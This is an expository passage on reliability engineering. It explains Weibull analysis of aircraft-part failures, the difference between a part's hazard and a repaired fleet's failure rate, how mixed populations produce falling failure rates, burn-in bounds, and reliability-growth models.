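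The fitting method also matters. At Pratt & Whitney, Abernethy and colleagues simulated fleets of 1,000 to 2,000 units with only 3 to 10 failures. When the true β was 5 and three units had failed, the typical fleet had 4 more failures in the following year. The typical forecast was 16 from a plotted line and 5 from maximum likelihood. Abernethy nevertheless recommends the plotted line as best practice, because its errors are usually on the cautious side and a plot can reveal faults in the data that a computed β would not show.

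However, a cautious forecast can make a repair look more effective than it was. After seven compressor cases cracked, engineers forecast that about 40 more would crack within two years, and the manufacturer began coating the cracked area. By the time of the handbook, only 15 engines had cracks beyond the critical limit, and Abernethy and colleagues credit the coating. The coating may well have worked, but the forecast came from a line fitted to seven failures and might have been too high anyway.

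A record of 1,940 rocket-motor firings with three failures is a more extreme case. A Weibull fit gave a β of about 8.1, which would mean that doubling a motor's age multiplies its hazard by about 137. With a β of 3, the hazard would only quadruple. The three failures also provide less information than three engine failures would, because a motor can be fired only once. A failed firing shows that the motor had gone bad by that age, but not when.

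A Bayesian reanalysis of such a record starts with a range of plausible values for β, weighted by what engineers know about the failure mechanism, and updates the weights using the data. It is a compromise between Weibayes, which fixes β at one value, and an ordinary fit, which would use the estimate of 8.1. With three failures the update is small, so the forecast depends heavily on the starting range. Unlike Weibayes, the Bayesian method includes the uncertainty about β in the forecast, which makes the forecast range wider.

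### Mixed failure modes and suspect batches

A fitted β can also be wrong because the record combines different kinds of failure. Abernethy and colleagues describe 19 failures among about 2,250 compressor bleed systems, which release air from the compressor when an engine starts. A single fit to all the data gave a β of 1.12, close to a constant hazard, which would have suggested that age hardly mattered. But the plotted points bent sharply instead of following a straight line. Ten of the failures had occurred at one base beside the ocean, where salt air and poor maintenance made the systems bind. β was 5.2 for that base alone, indicating rapid wear-out, and 0.84 for the other bases, indicating mild infant mortality.

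A mixture of only two failure modes shows up as a bend in the Weibull plot. According to Robert Abernethy, once five or more modes are mixed, the bends tend to disappear and β moves toward 1. The remedy is to examine the broken parts, sort the failures by cause and fit each cause separately, treating failures from all other causes as suspensions, though this leaves even fewer failures for each fit.

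A plot can also curve because some failures were never recorded. Engine controls with 71 failures among 261 units gave a β of 1.33, which suggests gentle wear-out, but the points curved. The engineers learned from the supplier that it ran every control for about 15 hours before delivery and repaired or discarded any that failed. When they subtracted those 15 hours from each age, the points straightened and β fell to 0.97, showing that the apparent wear-out had come from the factory test.

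Sometimes only some of the parts are at risk, as when a defective batch enters service. Three of the 978 afterburner fuel pumps in service on a fighter engine failed, and the problem was urgent because the escaping fuel could ignite. The fitted Weibull curve had a β of 10. If it had applied to all the pumps, 117 should already have failed. Abernethy and colleagues concluded that the fault was confined to a batch, although the makers could at first find no change in production.

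Two months later there were seven confirmed failures and two suspected ones, all with high serial numbers. A new fit to only the roughly 350 pumps numbered 650 and above gave an expected total of nine failures. It predicted 3 more in that group in the next month and 119 within a year. All pumps in the group with more than 175 hours were replaced, and no more failed in service. The cause was a cheaper plastic bearing cage that swelled on contact with alcohol in the fuel.

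The count of expected failures would not have been conclusive on its own. The bearing cages described earlier also had fewer failures than their curve implied, by a factor of two, and the more likely explanation there is a poorly fitted line. For the pumps, the difference was a factor of 39, and the serial numbers and laboratory work supported the same conclusion. Even so, the first β was far too high. It fell from 10 to 4.6 after inspectors found 15 more damaged bearings, which brought the total to 24 failures.

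### Does β stay the same after a part is modified?

Engineers who use Weibayes on a modified part usually assume that the modification changes η but not β. This would be exactly true if every modified part lasted *k* times as long as it otherwise would have. The share surviving to age *t* would then be the share of old parts that survived to *t*/*k*, which is exp[−(*t*/(*k*η))^β], a Weibull curve with the same β and a characteristic life of *k*η. Reducing the load on a part that still fails by the same mechanism might come close to this. Making the parts more uniform would probably raise β, because their lives would vary less, and a new failure mechanism could have any β.

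The best evidence for the assumption in the 1983 handbook comes from a gearbox housing used unchanged on two types of aircraft. At first β appeared to be 1.7 on one type, based on 23 cracked housings, and 2.8 on the other, based on 4. Two years later, with 62 and 13 cracks, the estimates were 1.72 and 1.81. The housings on the second type still had a shorter characteristic life, η, and measurements showed that they vibrated more. So a harsher load seems to have shortened η but barely changed β. However, this compares one design under two loads rather than an old design with a new one, and 13 cracks could easily be too few to reveal a moderate difference in β.

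A hydraulic pump is a more direct but weaker example. It had failed 38 times in service, with an η of about 2,190 hours. Two pumps then failed in a harsher bench test, where η was 140 hours, and Abernethy and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the slope, β, looked the same. Two redesigned pumps ran for 500 hours on the same bench without failing. Assuming a β of 2.7, the engineers calculated an η of 646 hours on the bench. They multiplied this by the old pump's ratio of service η to bench η to get about 10,000 hours in service. But two failures provide very little information about a slope, and because the redesigned pumps had no failures, the test could not show whether β had changed.

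β is not a fixed property of a part. The bleed systems' β was 0.84 or 5.2 depending on the base, even though the systems had not been modified, because a different mechanism caused failures beside the ocean. Abernethy and colleagues add that a redesign may introduce a new failure mode, which a Weibayes test may not detect.

A wrong β can also make a test much easier to pass than its designers intended. In one of the handbook's test plans, 14 units must each run 1,000 hours without failure to show that η is at least 2,000 hours. If β is 2.5, as the plan assumes, a set of units with η just under 2,000 hours has less than a 10 percent chance of passing. If β is really 4, the chance is 42 percent, because with a steeper hazard fewer units fail in the first 1,000 hours and more fail after the test has ended.

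## Why a repaired fleet's failure rate differs from a part's hazard

A Weibull curve describes only the time to a part's first failure. When an aircraft has a failure, mechanics repair it or replace the broken part and it flies again, so the same aircraft may have dozens of failures over its life.

### One failure or many

Ascher (1970), in *Hazard Functions, Renewal Rates and Peril Rates*, distinguished between parts, sockets and repairable systems. A part that nobody repairs fails once. A socket is a position in a machine that holds one part at a time, such as the mounting for a fuel pump. It gets a new part whenever the old one fails. A repairable system contains many sockets.

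The hazard describes the part. For a socket or a system, engineers use the rate of occurrence of failures. If *M*(*t*) is the expected number of failures by operating time *t*, the rate is its slope:

*m*(*t*) = d*M*(*t*)/d*t*

The hazard counts only parts that have not yet failed, while *m*(*t*) covers every system, however often it has failed before. In *m*(*t*), *t* is the total operating time of a machine rather than the age of a part, and the machine's parts may all have different ages.

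Engineers have drawn both a part's hazard and a repaired system's failure rate as bathtub curves. Krohn (1969), in *Hazard Versus Renewal Rate of Electronic Items*, complained that few engineers appreciated the distinction and that little data on electronic equipment supported either curve. The two curves can look alike for different reasons. A part's hazard falls early on as weak units drop out, but a system's rate can fall because mechanics find and correct that system's assembly faults. The system's rate may later rise because its parts are older on average or because repairs leave damage. The confusion still existed in 1984, when Ascher and Feingold included "misconceptions and their causes" in the subtitle of *Repairable systems reliability*.

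### Good as new or bad as old

How the rate develops depends on what a repair does. Two models mark the extremes.

In a renewal process, every repair makes the unit as good as new, so the times between failures are independent and follow the same distribution. This model suits a socket that always receives a new part. United's 1974 engine study in effect made the same assumption about whole engines when it reset an engine's age to zero after any shop repair.

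In a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a repair returns the unit to service exactly as worn as it was just before it failed, or "bad as old". The number of failures between times *a* and *b* has an average of Λ = *M*(*b*) − *M*(*a*), and the probability of exactly *n* failures is

exp(−Λ) Λⁿ / *n*!

"Nonhomogeneous" means only that the rate may change with time. A common choice is *M*(*t*) = (*t*/η)^β, which gives *m*(*t*) the same formula as the Weibull hazard. The shared formula and symbols have probably made it harder for engineers to distinguish a fleet's failure rate from a part's hazard. With β below 1, this model is also used for equipment whose design is improving.

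HBK, a supplier of reliability software, illustrates the second model with a car that gets a new starter. The car is hardly more reliable afterwards, because many other parts can still fail. Most real repairs lie between the extremes. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2007) reviews models that give the unit a "virtual age", so that an engine with 3,000 hours might behave after repair like one with 1,000.

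Ascher thought renewal generally implausible for a whole system, and he used a system of only two parts to show why. The times to its first and second failures are independent and follow the same distribution only if both parts have constant hazards. Otherwise, the repaired system differs from a new one because one of its parts is used. Suppose both parts have a β of 3 and an η of 4,642 hours, and either can stop the system. The first failure comes after 3,290 hours on average, but the long-run average gap between failures is only 2,072 hours. The average falls even though nothing is wrong with the replacements, because after the first failure the system has two new parts at once only by coincidence.

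### What a Weibull fit does to a list of repairs

Suppose one machine has run for the following times between failures, in this order:

500, 300, 200, 120, 60 and 20 hours

A machine that fails once in its first 600 hours and five times in the next 600 is plainly getting worse. If an engineer treats the gap before each of the six failures as a separate lifetime and fits a Weibull distribution by maximum likelihood, the result is a β of about 1.17 and an η of about 211 hours, which looks like a nearly constant hazard with an average life of 200 hours. The calculation doesn't use the order of the gaps, so the fit would be identical if they were reversed, running from 20 hours up to 500, even though that machine would be improving quickly.

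Even a β above 1 in a fit like this would not show that the gaps between failures were getting shorter over the machine's life. It would mean only that the machine became more likely to fail as time passed since its last repair.

HBK gives a fuller example, with three race cars that had 16 failures between them in tests. A Weibull fit to the distances between failures gives a β of 1.10 and a 57 percent chance that a car will finish its first 200-kilometer race. A nonhomogeneous Poisson process fitted to the same failures, in order, gives 87 percent. The first figure is too low because the Weibull fit includes the short distances between failures late in the tests. None of the cars failed in its first 200 kilometers, but one had failures 7 kilometers apart after more than 2,100 kilometers, and the fit treats this as if a new car had broken down after 7 kilometers.

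With three cars, 87 percent is a rough estimate too, and it assumes that a new engine leaves a car as bad as old. But HBK also simulated the cars component by component and got about 5 failures per car over ten races, compared with 6 from the Poisson process, so the second method is at least roughly consistent with the simulation.

An average failure rate also omits the order in which failures occurred. The US Air Force's standard measure is the mean time between failures. In *Effective Measurement of Reliability of Repairable USAF Systems*, Hogge (2012) argues that this measure at best arrives too late to act on and at worst misrepresents reliability. Hogge considers the ordered sequence of each unit's failure times the critical record, but the Air Force had no effective system for tracking individual items in that way.

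### A new fleet from its first hour

The difference between hazard and fleet rate is largest when all the parts are new. In this example, every aircraft in a fleet starts with one new part. The part has a β of 3 and an η of 4,642 hours, the same values as one of the curves assumed for the hundred parts in the Weibayes example. The table gives the expected number of failures per 1,000 hours under each model of repair.

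| Hours flown by each aircraft | A new part replaces each failed one | Repair leaves the part as worn as before |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 0.163 | 0.190 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 0.250 | 0.370 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 0.283 | 0.610 |
| 5,000–6,000 | 0.260 | 0.910 |
| 6,000–7,000 | 0.230 | 1.270 |
| 7,000–8,000 | 0.228 | 1.690 |
| Long run | 0.241 | Still rising |

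The right-hand column follows the part's own hazard, which keeps rising. With replacement, the rate rises at first for the same reason, then goes above its long-run level because many of the original parts wear out at around the same time. It dips when most aircraft have fairly new replacements, then settles at one failure per average part life as the parts' ages become mixed. The average life of a Weibull part is η × Γ(1 + 1/β), where Γ is the gamma function. Here that is 4,642 × 0.893, or about 4,145 hours.

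The settled rate does not depend on the shape of the hazard curve. Write μ for the average life. Once the ages are mixed, the share of sockets holding a part of age *a* is proportional to the chance that a part survives that long, and works out at *S*(*a*)/μ per hour of age. Multiplying this by the hazard at each age and adding up gives

∫ *h*(*a*) *S*(*a*)/μ d*a* = ∫ *f*(*a*)/μ d*a* = 1/μ

because *h*(*a*)*S*(*a*) is the failure density *f*(*a*), and the density adds up to 1. In this fleet the installed parts end up with an average age of about 2,350 hours.

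The long-run rate is about 24 times the average for the first 1,000 hours. An airline looking only at the rate could easily suspect a bad batch, although the parts are no worse than they were and the mechanics have done nothing wrong. The airline also can't judge the quality of repairs from the first 1,000 hours, since both columns begin at 0.010. By 8,000 hours, each aircraft will have had an average of 1.5 failures if failed parts are replaced with new ones and 5.1 if repairs leave them as worn as before.

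### The Air Force's simulation

In practice, aircraft join a fleet over months or years. Erickson and Hammond (1974), in *A Description of Expected Failure Rates of Newly Acquired Components*, studied the effect for the US Air Force, which planned spare parts as if every component's failure rate were constant from the start.

An imaginary squadron has ten aircraft, each flying 100 hours a month and carrying a camera and a power supply. Once the squadron is established, each type of unit fails five times a month, or once every 200 flying hours. The power supplies fail at random, while the cameras fail when their gears clog after a fairly regular period of use. If a new squadron stocks parts for five failures of each type a month, it will have about the right number for the power supplies. But its cameras will all run for two months without trouble and then fail almost together, so it will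 have too many camera spares at first and then run out.

Erickson and Hammond simulated 100 aircraft, with five entering service each month and each flying 120 hours a month. Each aircraft had one component with a Weibull-distributed life, which was replaced with a new one as soon as it failed. They simulated four years of service 40 times for each combination of β and average life, then compared the average monthly failure rates with the constant rate the Air Force would have predicted.

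With a β of 3 and an average life of 2,000 hours, the rate started at zero, stayed at least 40 percent below the prediction throughout the first year, and took 26 to 28 months to reach it. With a β of 0.5, the rate peaked at nearly seven times the prediction and had not settled after four years. Apart from random variation, the prediction was right from the beginning only when β was 1. The errors were small for short-lived components. With an average life of 50 hours and a β of 3, the monthly rate was never more than 16 percent from the prediction, because each component had been replaced a couple of times within its first month.

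In preliminary runs with fleets of 20 to 1,000 aircraft, fleet size had little effect on the failure rate as long as the same percentage of the fleet entered service each month. A large young fleet gives a more precise estimate of its current failure rate, but that rate is no closer to the eventual rate.

Erickson and Hammond did not compare their simulation with real failures, and they assumed perfect repairs and identical flying. Still, the delay follows from the arithmetic. If the parts with an η of 4,642 hours entered service on Erickson and Hammond's schedule, the fleet's rate would be about 0.05 failures per 1,000 hours in the month when the last aircraft arrived. It would be 0.17 a year later and would first reach 0.24 after about 40 months. Later deliveries add new parts to the average, so the fleet's rate understates the wear in the oldest aircraft.

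### Drenick's theorem

An engine or an aircraft has thousands of parts, and here the mathematics gives a more comforting result. In 1960 R. F. Drenick proved that a system made up of many ageing parts can have a nearly constant failure rate. If part *i* has an average life of μᵢ, the system's rate approaches

Λ = 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μₙ

and the chance of going *t* hours without a failure approaches exp(−Λ*t*), almost whatever the lifetimes of the individual parts look like.

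Telephone engineers had reached much the same result earlier. *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment* (Collins and Huzurbazar, 2014) explains that an exchange receives calls from thousands of subscribers. Each may have regular habits, but each calls rarely, and the combined stream looks random. Parts behave the same way. When one fails, a new one replaces it and the thousands of others carry on at whatever ages they have reached, so the failure gives almost no information about when the next will come.

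This also helps to explain the flat failure curves of complex equipment. While all the parts age together, their rising hazards must add up to a rising failure rate for the whole system. Once mechanics start replacing parts as they fail, the parts' ages diverge, and the system's failure rate can level off even though each part's hazard still rises with age.

The theorem has several conditions. Any one part's failure must stop the system, and the parts must fail independently. No part may account for more than a negligible share of the failures. Mechanics must replace each failed part at once with one that is as good as new, or repair it to that standard. The system must also have run long enough for the ages of its parts to become mixed. (There is a technical condition on very young parts as well, which the usual lifetime distributions satisfy.)

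Collins and Huzurbazar simulated systems that had already reached equilibrium, and the times between failures were close to exponential with as few as ten parts whose lifetimes followed gamma distributions. Systems with more varied lifetime distributions needed more parts. Wu (2019), in *Superimposed Renewal Processes in Reliability*, started with new systems of 250 to 20,000 sockets. Some had identical parts with a β of 1.5, and others had parts with β anywhere from 0.5 to 4. In every case the failure rate rose at first and then leveled off.

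Some of these conditions are doubtful for aircraft at any age. A bird strike can damage many parts at once, so their failures are not independent. The Boeing 727's generator bearings caused more than a negligible share of the generator's failures. Collins and Huzurbazar leave open how good the repairs have to be, and note that "bad as old" repair is typical of some systems.

### Why the theorem does not help a young fleet

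A young fleet doesn't meet the condition that parts be of mixed ages, and the resulting error grows with the number of parts. An assembly of 100 of the parts described above, which fails when any one of them does, will fail every 41 hours on average in the long run. But when all the parts are new, the first failure takes 893 hours on average, nearly 22 times as long. With two parts the ratio was 1.6. For *n* identical parts with a β of 3, the ratio is *n*^(2/3).

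The times between failures may not reveal that a system is still young. Blumenthal, Greenwood and Herbach (1984), in *Series Systems and Reliability Demonstration Tests*, found that these times follow the exponential distribution before equilibrium too, but with an average that keeps changing. An engineer could check a short stretch of early service, find the random pattern that a constant rate would produce, and wrongly conclude that the rate will stay constant.

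They warn that estimating the life of fully aged systems from partly aged ones can be "very misleading", and that acceptance tests may expose the buyer to an unacceptable risk of approving poor equipment. Suppose a contract requires at least 200 hours between failures, and the supplier runs ten of the 100-part assemblies for 500 hours each. Equipment that just met the requirement at a constant failure rate would fail about 25 times in those 5,000 hours. The new assemblies would fail only once or twice, so they would pass easily, but they would eventually fail about five times as often as the contract allows.

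Herbach, Greenwood and Blumenthal, in *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems*, add that much equipment does not last long enough to reach the steady state. The constant rate is a limit that its failure rate would have approached had it stayed in service.

A system's failure rate can also appear to settle too soon if its parts have very different lives. For example, a system might have 5 parts that last 500 hours on average and 400 that last 20,000, all with a β of 3. The combined failure rate of the short-lived parts settles at 10 per 1,000 hours within the first couple of thousand hours. At 3,000 hours the long-lived parts add only about 1 more, which few operators would notice. They eventually add 20, so a total rate that had looked stable at about 10 would rise to 30.

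## How mixing good and bad units produces a falling rate

A service record can also mislead in the other direction, making equipment seem to become more reliable with use when no unit has improved. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted 2000), by the statistician Frank Proschan, gives an example from the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. When the times between failures were pooled across the fleet, the hazard seemed to fall. The longer a system had run since its last failure, the less likely it appeared to fail in the next hour. But the hazard was constant on each aircraft, and higher on some aircraft than on others.

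### Proschan's air conditioners

The records came from 17 Boeing 720s. According to Lindqvist, Proschan first tested whether the gaps between failures on each aircraft were getting longer or shorter, and found no significant trend when he combined the results. In a similar test, he could not reject a constant hazard for each aircraft. He then pooled all the gaps and tested whether the aircraft shared the same constant hazard. If they did, a result as extreme as his would have had a probability of 0.007.

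The pooled hazard falls because aircraft with high failure rates produce mostly short gaps, so the gaps that have already lasted a long time belong disproportionately to the more reliable aircraft.

Mechanics repaired the air conditioners and the aircraft kept flying, so the bad units stayed in the fleet. If each aircraft's failure rate stays constant, so does the fleet's total, despite the falling curve. An airline that used the curve as a forecast would have wrongly expected failures to become less frequent.

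Lindqvist refitted the same data with a model in which each aircraft has its own failure rate and all the rates can drift over time. He confirmed that the rates differed between aircraft, with a standard deviation of about a third of the average rate. He also found a slight trend that Proschan's tests had not detected (*p* = 0.022). The rate rose as the 0.16 power of operating time, or about 12 percent with each doubling. The air conditioners were, if anything, getting slightly worse, even though the pooled gaps made them look as if they were improving.

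### The mixture theorem

Proschan's explanation relied on a theorem that he had proved with Richard Barlow and Albert Marshall. If several groups of units each have a hazard that is constant or falling, the hazard of the mixture can't rise. For constant hazards the proof is short. Let a share *p*ᵢ of the units have hazard λᵢ. By age *t*, the share of the survivors that belong to group *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*t*) = *p*ᵢ exp(−λᵢ*t*) / Σ *p*ⱼ exp(−λⱼ*t*)

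and the hazard of the whole population is the average over the survivors, *h*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*t*) λᵢ. Differentiating gives

d*h*/d*t* = −Σ *w*ᵢ(*t*) [λᵢ − *h*(*t*)]²

The sum on the right is the variance of the hazard among the surviving units. A variance is never negative, so the population's hazard falls as long as the survivors' hazards differ, and it falls fastest when they differ most.

Suppose a manufacturer delivers 1,000 units. Of these, 100 are weak, with a hazard of 0.01 per hour, and 900 are good, with a hazard of 0.0001 per hour. Nobody repairs or replaces units that fail.

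| Age | Weak units left | Good units lost | Weak share of survivors | Hazard per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 100 hours | 37 | 9 | 4.0% | 0.49 |
| 200 hours | 14 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 300 hours | 5 | 27 | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 500 hours | 1 | 44 | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 hours | 0 | 86 | 0% | 0.10 |

The population's hazard falls tenfold in 500 hours, although each unit is as likely to fail in its next hour as it was when new. The average failure rate over the first 500 hours is 0.32 per 1,000 hours, about three times the rate over the following 500. An operator who ordered spares based on the first figure would buy far too many.

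Whether the fleet's failure rate falls depends on what the operator does with failed units. If it replaces each one with a new unit from the same supply, a tenth of the replacements are also weak. Units last 9,010 hours on average, so the fleet's rate settles at about 0.11 failures per 1,000 hours, slightly above the good units' rate. If the operator repairs each unit and returns it with its original weakness, as seems to have happened with the air conditioners, the fleet's rate stays at 1.09 indefinitely.

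When the units are ageing, the slope of the population's hazard is the average slope of the units' own hazards minus the same variance. A mixture can therefore hide wear-out. In the example, the variance starts at 0.0000088 per hour squared. If every unit's hazard rose at that rate, which would double a good unit's hazard in about 11 hours, the population's hazard would look flat at first.

### What burn-in removes

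Manufacturers use this effect when they burn in new equipment, usually by running every item until the infant-mortality period is over. *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process* (Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer, 1966), written for NASA's Apollo program, attributes infant mortality to a small percentage of defective items in an otherwise standard population.

The table can also help in choosing a burn-in length. A run of 200 hours would eliminate 86 of the 100 weak units, along with 18 good ones. Extending the run from 300 to 500 hours would eliminate only about 4 more weak units and another 17 good ones. However long the run, the hazard of the delivered units can't fall below 0.10 per 1,000 hours, because burn-in removes units without strengthening the rest. If the good units wear out, a long burn-in also uses up some of their life.

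Acceptance runs, in which a manufacturer or repair shop tests a finished unit before releasing it, are usually much shorter. The supplier of the engine controls in the Weibull examples ran each one for about 15 hours. A run that long would expose only 14 of the 100 weak units here. It is better suited to finding gross assembly errors, such as an unlubricated bearing.

After a burn-in, the manufacturer needs to know what hazard remains. Barlow and colleagues derived an upper limit that does not require a Weibull curve or any other particular formula. If the test stops at the *r*th failure, after a total running time *T* across all the items, the 95 percent upper limit on the hazard at that moment is

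χ²₀.₉₅(2*r*) / (2*T*)

where χ²₀.₉₅(2*r*) is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2*r* degrees of freedom. In their deliberately small example, ten items go on test and six fail, after 4, 9, 11, 18, 27 and 38 hours (the choice of hours is only for illustration). The total running time is 259 hours, and the limit is 21.03/518, or 0.041 per hour.

The formula is the standard one for a constant hazard, but it is also safe for a falling hazard. The items then fail at least as fast during the test as they would at the final rate, so the limit is, if anything, too high. The maximum-likelihood method for a falling hazard gives a lower best single estimate, 0.030 per hour up to the third failure and 0.018 by the sixth.

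Such an estimate can be absurdly low when failures stop. If the same test ran for a fixed 50 hours and nothing failed after 38, the maximum-likelihood hazard for the last 12 hours would be zero. The upper limit would still be 0.035 per hour, which is a much better guide to what we can conclude from four surviving items.

The limit holds only if the hazard at the end of the test is no higher than at any earlier point, and it applies only to the end of the test. Neither the formula nor the burn-in protects against a defect that takes years to cause a failure.

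### A bad batch that fails late

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 turbine disks contain a flaw that makes them fail by fatigue, with a β of 5 and an η of 6,000 flights. The other 950 have a constant hazard of 1 per million flights. At 1,000 flights the group's hazard is still about 1 per million, so the flaw can't be detected from the failure record. The hazard reaches 3.5 per million at 3,000 flights and about 17 at 6,000. By 9,000 flights it has fallen back to about 1, because nearly all the flawed disks have broken.

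A test equivalent to 100 flights would have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a flawed disk, so the manufacturer would have to find the flaw some other way, such as by examining the metal. An airline can't rely on failures to remove the bad disks from the fleet, as it might with a cheap electronic unit, because a broken disk can destroy the engine and damage the aircraft.

Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G-JM, which powers many Airbus A320neo airliners, had a defect of this kind. Some of the powdered metal used in its disks was contaminated, which can cause fatigue cracks to start early. Airlines began flying the engine in 2016, and Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, disclosed the problem in July 2023. RTX traced it to parts made between late 2015 and 2021 and expected airlines to remove about 1,200 engines for inspection. In August the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of the high-pressure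 turbine hubs, after a compressor rotor failed in one engine and the crew abandoned the takeoff. In September RTX said it expected 600 to 700 more shop visits between 2023 and 2026 than it had planned.

The date of manufacture was more useful here than the fleet's failure rate, because a sound disk and a contaminated one could have flown the same number of hours without trouble and still have very different chances of failing later. Serial numbers likewise helped identify the bad afterburner fuel pumps, although several pumps had to fail before anyone knew which numbers to look for.

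### Telling a mixture from real improvement

If each unit can fail only once, failure times alone can't distinguish a mixture from real improvement. Suppose the units have constant hazards that vary around an average of λ according to a gamma distribution, and let δ be the variance of those hazards divided by λ². The hazard of the population is then

*h*(*t*) = λ / (1 + δλ*t*)

A population of identical units that each became less likely to fail in exactly this way would have the same survival curve. Observing more units would make the curve more precise but no easier to interpret. Barlow and colleagues cite evidence that integrated circuits had a hazard close to that of a Weibull distribution with a β of 0.5, but this could have happened because weak circuits dropped out, because circuits became more stable in use, or both.

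Repeated failures of the same unit can show whether a falling rate comes from a mixture of good and bad units or from improving equipment, if the operator records the serial number and running time at each failure. In a stable mixture, the units that fail often in their first year also tend to fail often in their second, and no unit's rate changes much. If the equipment is improving, the rates of individual units fall. Lindqvist cautions that one unit's history is not enough, because a run of failures might mean that the unit was always bad or that each failure made the next more likely.

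The spread of the failure counts is another clue. If every unit has the same constant rate and flies the same hours, the variance of the counts should be about equal to their average, μ. Differences between units increase the variance to

μ + δμ²

Lindqvist's estimate of δ for the air conditioners was about 0.11. With an average of 10 failures per aircraft, the variance would be 21 instead of 10, which should be detectable in a moderately large fleet. With an average of 2, it would be 2.4 instead of 2, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance. A young fleet may therefore contain good and bad aircraft but have too few recorded failures to identify them.

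Under the same model, an aircraft with 20 failures when the average is 10 has an expected future failure rate of (20 + 1/δ) / (10 + 1/δ) times the fleet average. This is about 1.5 times the average rather than 2, because the aircraft has probably been both bad and unlucky. If an airline repaired only the aircraft with the worst records, their failure rates would fall somewhat even if the repairs did nothing.

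One aircraft's history is also a weak basis for judging a trend. Wu, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, reanalyzed one of Proschan's aircraft, number 7913, with a model in which each gap between failures is longer or shorter than the last by a constant percentage. They estimated that each gap was about 1.4 percent longer than the last, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.9 percent longer to 3 percent shorter. At those limits, the gaps would have roughly tripled or nearly halved over 20 failures.

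The operator should also record the running time of units that never failed, each unit's production batch, where it has flown, and the date of every repair or modification, so that an analyst can compare many units at once. Where a unit has flown matters because climate and routes can make identical units fail at different rates. With these records, the analyst can compare the same units before and after a change. A fleet average, by contrast, could fall simply because the airline had retired its worst aircraft.

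## How design changes shift the rate

A fleet's failure rate can also fall because the manufacturer finds and corrects faults in a part's design, which engineers call reliability growth. Unlike the falling failure rate of a mixed population, this reflects a real improvement in the modified units. But it continues only as long as someone keeps making corrections, and some corrections don't work.

### From the first failure to a modified fleet

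About a year after the Pratt & Whitney JT4 entered airline service, two of the engines had critical failures within three months. Nowlan and Heap attribute both to notch wear in the third-stage turbine blades. The wear loosened a blade before causing a failure, so mechanics began checking frequently for loose blades. United removed many engines as a result, and no more failed in service from this cause.

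Meanwhile, engineers redesigned the blade. United began installing the new "low-swirl" version halfway through the following year, and removals fell as more engines received it. United dropped the inspection about three years after the first two failures, when inspectors were no longer finding loose blades.

As with the CF6-6, anyone who counted only failures in service would have missed the wear, because inspections caught worn blades before they failed. Failures in service had stopped well before the new blades arrived, although the old blades were wearing as fast as ever.

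Engine removals are a better guide to the blade's condition, but they can mislead too. The first fleet-wide inspection finds all the wear that has built up since the engines entered service, while later inspections find only the wear since the previous one. Removals therefore drop sharply after the first round, even if the design hasn't changed.

United relied on inspection because two failures were far too few to set an age limit. A very short limit might also have grounded the fleet for lack of labor and spare parts.

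On one engine, compressor disks were breaking at very low ages, and inspection could not detect any warning. Pilots were told to hold the aircraft on its brakes at the end of the runway while they applied takeoff thrust. Stress on the disk peaked at that moment and eased as the metal warmed, so a disk that survived was unlikely to break in flight. The procedure reduced failures in flight but did not make the disks any stronger, and several broke on the ground at considerable expense.

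### The JT8D and the improvable failure rate

In the JT8D engine's early years of service, its hazard rate rose linearly with age, with no distinct wear-out zone. The slope flattened gradually between 1964 and 1971 as engineers removed the dominant failure modes.

Frequent failures helped speed up the engine's early corrections because they brought unmodified engines into the shop, where mechanics could install the new parts. A rare but dangerous fault in an otherwise reliable engine might take much longer to remove, unless a regulator or the manufacturer recalls the engines.

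Nowlan and Heap call the part of the failure rate that design changes will eventually remove the "improvable" failure rate. If an engine starts at 2 failures per 1,000 hours and engineers expect it to settle at 0.3, the improvable rate is 1.7. It often shrinks by a constant percentage each year, by as much as 40 percent for airline engines. If that percentage is *d*, written as a fraction, the total rate after *y* years is

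0.3 + 1.7 × (1 − *d*)^*y*

| Years in service | Failures per 1,000 hours, *d* = 40% | Failures per 1,000 hours, *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

At 40 percent a year, the rate falls by 0.68 in the first year but by only 0.09 in the fifth. An airline that extended the first year's fall in a straight line would expect no failures by the end of the third year. The fastest improvement requires a large fleet, which supplies the failure data and spreads the cost of redesign over many engines.

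The floor of 0.3 is partly economic. Once the dominant failure modes are gone, each remaining one may cause too few failures to justify a redesign. Some organizations approve a change only if it will pay for itself within about two years. A fault that appears when the equipment is near retirement may therefore lead to more inspections instead of a redesign.

This kind of curve can produce useful forecasts. In December 1965 United forecast the failure rate of a Pratt & Whitney engine, probably the JT8D judging by the dates, and the forecast was reasonably accurate until 1968. Then a new failure mode became dominant and pushed the rate above the forecast. Engineers took nearly three years to eliminate it, and the rate then fell back to the predicted level. The forecast had the long-term trend right, but an airline that had used it to order spare engines for 1969 would have had too few. Nowlan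 and Heap give only this one comparison, which is little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

### The Duane and Crow power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described growth in terms of accumulated operating time rather than calendar time. He plotted the cumulative failure rates of several products, including aircraft generators and a jet engine, on logarithmic scales, and the points lay close to straight lines. Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, later turned this pattern into a statistical model. It is the nonhomogeneous Poisson process already described for repaired systems, with an exponent below 1. If *T* is the total operating time, the expected number of failures is

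*M*(*T*) = *λT*^β

where *λ* sets the scale. Dividing by *T* gives the cumulative rate, the average over the whole record. Differentiating gives the current rate:

cumulative rate = *λT*^(β−1)

current rate = β*λT*^(β−1)

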